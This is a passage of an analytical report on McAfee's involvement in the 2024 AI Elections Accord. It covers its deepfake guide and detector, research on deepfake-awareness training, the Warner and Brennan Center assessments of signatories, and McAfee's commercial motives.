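McAfee also asked readers to report suspected deepfakes to the platform that hosted them and then submit the links through the Smart AI Hub, so the company could train its detector on the fakes.

McAfee does not appear to have published download figures for the guide or visitor numbers for the hub, so there is little evidence of how many people used them. Fox Business mentioned the guide at the end of its article on the autumn survey, so some people outside McAfee's usual audience will have heard of it. The guide's voting advice applied only to the United States.

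### Do warnings help people tell real from fake?

Early in the campaign, Elon University's *New survey finds most Americans expect AI abuses will affect 2024 election* (2024) suggested that awareness of AI risks might make voters more careful with political information, or might lead them to lose confidence in themselves and in institutions and withdraw from civic life.

*Designing Effective Digital Literacy Interventions for Boosting Deepfake Discernment* (Geissler, Robertson and Feuerriegel, 2025) reviews earlier studies in which tips helped people recognise fake images but also made them worse at recognising real ones. Such tips do voters more harm than good if most of the pictures they see are genuine.

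In their own experiment, short lessons improved recognition of fake images by up to 13 percentage points without reducing trust in real ones. They assigned 1,200 Americans to either a control group or one of five lessons: written tips, tips with example pictures, a game, practice with feedback, or an explanation of how AI generates images. Participants then judged 15 images, 10 of them fake.

Some of the tips closely resemble McAfee's, such as those about malformed hands and impossible shadows, and the experiment used the same picture of the Pope. The result is therefore encouraging for McAfee's advice on photos, but it does not apply to the guide as a whole. Participants saw one brief tip at a time and knew that some of the images would be fake, whereas a voter had to find a long PDF, read it and remember the advice while scrolling. The experiment also did not cover audio or video.

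Another result, on media literacy training, is weaker than it looks. *Human detection of political speech deepfakes across transcripts, audio, and video* cites a study of 94 people in which the training raised accuracy by 24 percentage points. But 25 of the 29 videos were fake, so someone who called every video fake would have scored 86%. Much of the gain could have come from training that made people more suspicious without making them better at telling real videos from fake ones.

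*Don't Panic Yet* cites an analysis of more than 194,000 participants in 40 countries, which found that people are good at spotting false news but tend to doubt true news too much. Some of McAfee's messages risked adding to that doubt. In its April release, the company told consumers that "Seeing is no longer believing" and that they could no longer trust their own eyes and instincts. Six months later, it told readers of the guide to be their own lie detectors. Unlike the April slogan, the advice to check sources helps people confirm genuine material as well as reject fakes.

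Awareness campaigns may nevertheless have done some good in 2024. Daniel Schiff of Purdue University, who helps run a database of political deepfakes, told PolitiFact that detection, public-awareness efforts and outright bans had all mattered. This was his opinion of their combined effect, and it doesn't indicate how much McAfee contributed. The approach still had support in 2026, when Tim Harper of the Center for Democracy and Technology urged platforms, in The American Prospect's *American Politics Inundated With AI Deepfakes*, to renew their 2024 election commitments and help voters recognise AI-generated content.

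## How did outside reviewers rate McAfee, and what did it stand to gain?

Senator Mark Warner and the Brennan Center both asked McAfee what it had done under the Tech Accord, and both relied on its answers without testing its deepfake detector. The Brennan Center rated McAfee above the two other commercial security companies that had signed. But one of McAfee's two top ratings was for a product it was selling, based on technology it had announced before joining the accord.

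### Warner's questions and McAfee's reply

Warner, who then chaired the Senate Intelligence Committee, wrote to the signatories on 14 May 2024 and gave them ten days to answer. *Senate Intel Chairman Pushes Companies to Follow Through On Commitments* (2024), from the Office of Senator Mark Warner, reproduces the letter and its nine questions. Five mainly concerned AI generators, social platforms or the labelling of AI content. The other four were more relevant to McAfee. They covered public education in countries with elections, including the "engagement rate" so far, resources for independent media and civil society groups, work with candidates and election officials, and whether the company had developed widely available detection tools.

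According to the Brennan Center's summary of McAfee's reply, the company told Warner that it was working on Project Mockingbird. It said it had researched fake election websites and the public's ability to spot AI-generated content, and had been in touch with the National Security Agency and CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency. It also described its blogs, news hub and work with journalists, and said it was preparing more detailed alerts about prominent deepfakes. The summary includes no engagement rate and mentions no work with candidates, election officials or other technology companies.

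Warner published the replies of 20 companies on 7 August. In *Chairman Warner Shares Responses from AI Companies on Efforts to Crack Down* (Office of Senator Mark Warner, 2024), he saw "promising avenues" for cooperation but criticised the signatories as a group. Many had policies against misuse but told him little about how they enforced them, and few gave victims of impersonation a clear way to report it. He also found that they did little sustained work with local media, civic institutions and election officials, and had no robust system for sharing information about harmful fakes.

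He did not single out McAfee. The criticisms about enforcement and reporting channels were aimed at companies with AI models or platforms. The other two criticisms apply to McAfee, which could have offered its detection technology to local newsrooms and election offices, or told other companies about the fakes it found.

### How the Brennan Center rated the signatories

The Brennan Center considered three occasions when companies could report their progress: Warner's letter, the September 2024 update on the accord's website, and its own request in December. It rated each company on the eight commitments for each occasion and kept the best of the three ratings. A company could therefore get full credit for work it had mentioned only once.

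The Brennan Center accepted companies' claims as true without checking them. According to its appendix, it rated a commitment "met" when a company reported specific actions that covered most of the accord's examples, and "partly met" when the company reported only some of this or gave too little detail. It rated a commitment "not applicable" if the company said it was, or if the company's products gave it no reasonable way to comply.

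Across all signatories, 65.5% of the "not met" ratings went to companies that had sent no report on that occasion, and the rest went to companies whose report left out the commitment. The ratings are therefore a better guide to what companies reported than to what they did.

McAfee used two of the three occasions. On 18 December, the Center asked signatories to list their specific efforts under each numbered commitment by 16 January. Twelve of the 27 signatories responded, but McAfee did not. The deadline was not strict, since the Center still rated Amazon's reply, *Request for Amazon statement on AI voluntary commitments before January 16th* (Schrantz, 2025), which came twelve days late.

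| Commitment | Reply to Warner | September 2024 update | December 2024 request | Final rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Technology | Not applicable | Not applicable | No reply | Not applicable |
| 2. Assessing AI models | Not applicable | Not applicable | No reply | Not applicable |
| 3. Detection | Partly met | Met | No reply | Met |
| 4. Addressing content | Not applicable | Not applicable | No reply | Not applicable |
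| 5. Work across the industry | Not met | Not met | No reply | Not met |
| 6. Transparency | Not applicable | Not applicable | No reply | Not applicable |
| 7. Civil society and experts | Partly met | Not met | No reply | Partly met |
| 8. Public awareness | Met | Met | No reply | Met |

The Center rated McAfee "partly met" for civil society and experts because of its reply to Warner. The Center wanted specific examples of work with civil society or academics, which McAfee had not given. In September McAfee also left out its contacts with government agencies, and its September rating fell to "not met".

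### Do the ratings hold up?

The Center first rated McAfee "partly met" on detection because its detector was not yet out, then raised the rating to "met" based on McAfee's report that the detector had launched in August. The Center did not consider how accurate the detector was or how few people could run it.

The rating was also generous by the Center's own standard. The accord's examples for this commitment include detection technology, content moderation, disclosure by people who post AI content, and a way for users to report fakes. McAfee's product matched only the first, though the accord presents these examples as optional.

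The "not applicable" mark for commitment 1, which covers classifiers, is harder to defend. The Center credited the voice-cloning company ElevenLabs under both commitments 1 and 3 for a program that recognises speech made with its own tools. By the same standard, McAfee would probably have earned at least a "partly met".

The Center rated the detection service TrueMedia "not met" on the transparency commitment but exempted McAfee, so withholding figures on how many people used its detector did not hurt McAfee's rating.

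The rating for public awareness is easier to defend. Google received "partly met" for a September statement that it supported media literacy, because the statement named no specific actions. McAfee named a website and articles about particular fakes, though the Center did not require evidence that anyone had read them.

McAfee's arrangement with Yahoo News and its late-October election guide both came too late for the September update. The Center considered only what companies sent it and the pages they linked to, so McAfee would have had to report them in response to the December request, and it reported neither. Supplying an image detector to Yahoo News was the closest McAfee came to sharing its tools with another company, and it might have raised McAfee's "not met" rating for work across the industry.

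### How did other security and detection companies do?

Three other signatories resemble McAfee. Trend Micro and Gen sell security software, and TrueMedia ran a deepfake detection service. The table shows their final ratings from the Brennan Center.

| Commitment | McAfee | Trend Micro | Gen | TrueMedia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Technology | Not applicable | Not applicable | Not applicable | Partly met |
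| 2. Assessing AI models | Not applicable | Not applicable | Not applicable | Not applicable |
| 3. Detection | Met | Partly met | Not applicable | Partly met |
| 4. Addressing content | Not applicable | Not applicable | Partly met | Not applicable |
| 5. Work across the industry | Not met | Not met | Not met | Partly met |
| 6. Transparency | Not applicable | Not applicable | Not applicable | Not met |
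| 7. Civil society and experts | Partly met | Not met | Not met | Met |
| 8. Public awareness | Met | Partly met | Not met | Met |

Trend Micro told Warner that it would soon release a deepfake detector and was "potentially open" to sharing information about fakes. It had created nothing specifically for independent media or civil society groups, which it attributed to its focus on cybersecurity. It did not contribute to the September update or answer the Center's December request. Gen answered only the December request, pointing to AI policies on its blog.

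McAfee therefore did better than both, although partly because it reported more often. The ratings are also inconsistent between similar companies. The Center judged Gen on how it addressed deceptive content but not on detection, and did the opposite for McAfee.

The comparison with TrueMedia is the least convincing. TrueMedia ran ten AI models to identify fakes and offered its tools free to journalists and fact-checkers, yet the Center rated it only "partly met" for detection because its reply to Warner did not specifically discuss "deceptive AI election content", a phrase McAfee had used in its September statement. TrueMedia's free tools were arguably more useful to voters than McAfee's warnings on a small number of laptops.

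### What did McAfee stand to gain?

McAfee charged for the detector. In its launch announcement, it offered buyers of suitable Lenovo PCs a free 30-day trial, with US prices then starting at $9.99 for the first year. Gupta had earlier reported a more generous plan to include the technology in McAfee+ at no additional cost, but this was not a firm promise, as McAfee had warned in its January announcement that all the information was "subject to change".

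Sales of the detector alone cannot have mattered much to a company of McAfee's size. If a million people had each paid $9.99, McAfee would have taken in about $10 million, less than 0.1 per cent of the $14 billion at which Permira valued the company in 2022. McAfee probably stood to gain more from a place on new laptops, where it could win customers for its other subscriptions.

The arrangement with Lenovo also gave both companies something to advertise. Lenovo needed reasons for people to buy an AI PC, and for nearly a month it was the only manufacturer that could offer McAfee's detector. McAfee said that running the detector on the laptop itself improved privacy, speed and battery life. These advantages are real, but they did not depend on exclusivity, since other manufacturers also sold PCs with the necessary kind of chip.

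In the longer term, McAfee also hoped to use such chips for more than deepfake detection. Steve Grobman told Axios that software on the PC could improve malware detection by examining everything a person sees, which would be impractical and intrusive to do in the cloud.

The surveys helped to sell the product. In the launch announcement, a Lenovo executive cited McAfee's own survey from early 2024, which found that 64% of people were more concerned about deepfakes than a year before. When McAfee published that survey in April, Grobman advised people to "use AI to beat AI" and recommended the company's audio detection technology, as SecurityInfoWatch reported. The technology went on sale four months later. McAfee had a commercial reason to choose questions and headlines that made deepfakes seem common, though this does not make the survey answers false.

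The videos that people submitted were also useful to McAfee. At the launch, the company said it would analyse them and use what it learned to educate people. In its October election guide, it added that they would help train the detector. The detector did not send users' audio to McAfee, so submissions gave the company a way to collect fakes that people had come across. Voters could also benefit from a better detector, but those who submitted videos and did not have a suitable PC could not run it.

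McAfee's owners include the private equity firms Advent and Permira. Such firms usually buy companies to sell them later at a profit, so they have an interest in subscription growth and a good public reputation. That interest applies to everything McAfee does and is not evidence of why it signed the accord.

### What did the accord add?

McAfee announced its deepfake detector, Project Mockingbird, more than five weeks before signing the accord, and presented the accord as support for work already under way. McAfee would very probably have put the detector on sale even without the accord.

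McAfee also described the product differently to different audiences. In its launch announcement of 21 August, it mentioned neither the accord nor any election. Its examples were a fake Warren Buffett investment scheme, a Taylor Swift cookware giveaway and a politician's words. A few weeks later, McAfee said in its statement for the AI Elections Accord that it had launched the same product "with the upcoming U.S. election on the horizon" and called the initiative extraordinarily important for fighting misinformation.

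Companies outside the accord also worked on election deepfakes. One of them, the voice authentication company Pindrop, had identified the speech generator behind the fake Biden robocall. Biometric Update's *Counterattack launched against voice deepfakes for election meddling* reports that Pindrop then formed the Election Communication Defense Grid, a partnership with the call-screening service YouMail. That work concerned phone calls, which McAfee's detector could not check.

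The accord could have made the most difference in work that a company had little commercial reason to do alone, such as sharing warning signals with competitors. McAfee reported no such work. The accord did bring some public scrutiny, because it led Warner and the Brennan Center to ask questions that McAfee would not otherwise have faced. It also brought good publicity and required little in return. The Brennan Center concluded that the lack of compulsory reporting let many signatories enjoy "the public goodwill" of signing without having to account for what they did next.

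### Is it a problem that McAfee charged for its detector?

A paid product can still protect the people who buy it, and the accord did not require companies to give their tools away. Sales can also pay for the continual retraining that detectors need. TrueMedia offered its tools for free and shut down on 14 January 2025, after announcing that it would make its technology open source. The Brennan Center does not say why it closed, so the closure does not prove that free detection is unaffordable, but users of a free service cannot be sure it will last either.

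Several other signatories did offer free tools, as they reported to the AI Elections Accord:

- ElevenLabs let anyone upload a recording to check whether its own tools had generated it.
- Microsoft worked with TrueMedia to give governments, civil society groups and journalists free tools for verifying media.
- Adobe supported Content Credentials, a free, open-source label that records how someone made and edited a file.
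- OpenAI shared a detector for images from its DALL·E 3 model with research labs and journalism non-profits.

Unlike McAfee's product, none of these four offered ordinary voters automatic warnings while they watched videos. The ElevenLabs checker recognised only ElevenLabs audio, and Adobe's labels help only when the maker of an image attaches them. The tools from Microsoft and OpenAI were for professionals.

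Offering free tools also served ElevenLabs and Adobe commercially, since both sell AI generators and benefit when people trust them. But McAfee would have lost few consumer sales by giving free access to journalists and fact-checkers, who can pass on what they find to a large audience. The company accepted suspicious videos from the public through its Smart AI Hub, but it described no programme for newsrooms or election offices, although Warner had asked about both.

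McAfee later came closer to its original plan. In May 2025, six months after the US election, it added Scam Detector, which checks texts, emails and videos for scams, to all its core plans at no extra cost (McAfee, 2025). TechRadar's *McAfee is now bundling its Scam Detector with all its antivirus plans* pointed out that people still had to pay for a subscription and recommended free alternatives such as Bitdefender's Scamio, though Scamio does not detect deepfake videos.

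### After the accord expired

As the accord's term ended, Just Security's *The Munich Security Conference Provides an Opportunity to Improve* called it "an admirable start" that lacked concrete benchmarks. The article urged companies to make their election work permanent and to follow the Santa Clara Principles, a transparency standard for social media companies that covers the accuracy of automated decisions. A detector company that followed these principles would have to publish more than a single accuracy figure.

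Senator Mark Warner did not send McAfee his second letter, dated 16 March 2026, which went to 17 recipients, but this was not a judgement on the company's record. His office's list also omits Trend Micro, Gen and Truepic, and includes several companies that had never signed the accord, such as Midjourney, Canva and Reddit.

One of his recommendations could nevertheless bring McAfee business. He asked platforms to build their own classifiers or "enlist third-party detection solutions" for unlabeled manipulated media. McAfee could reach far more voters by supplying a platform than by selling a detector to laptop owners.

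Warner described the 2024 accord and a few other voluntary efforts as "some of the only meaningful interventions" available before the midterms, and mentioned no successor. In June 2026, civil society groups were still asking companies to recommit to the original eight steps. So the signatories had probably not renewed the pledge as a group by then, although individual companies may have continued the work.
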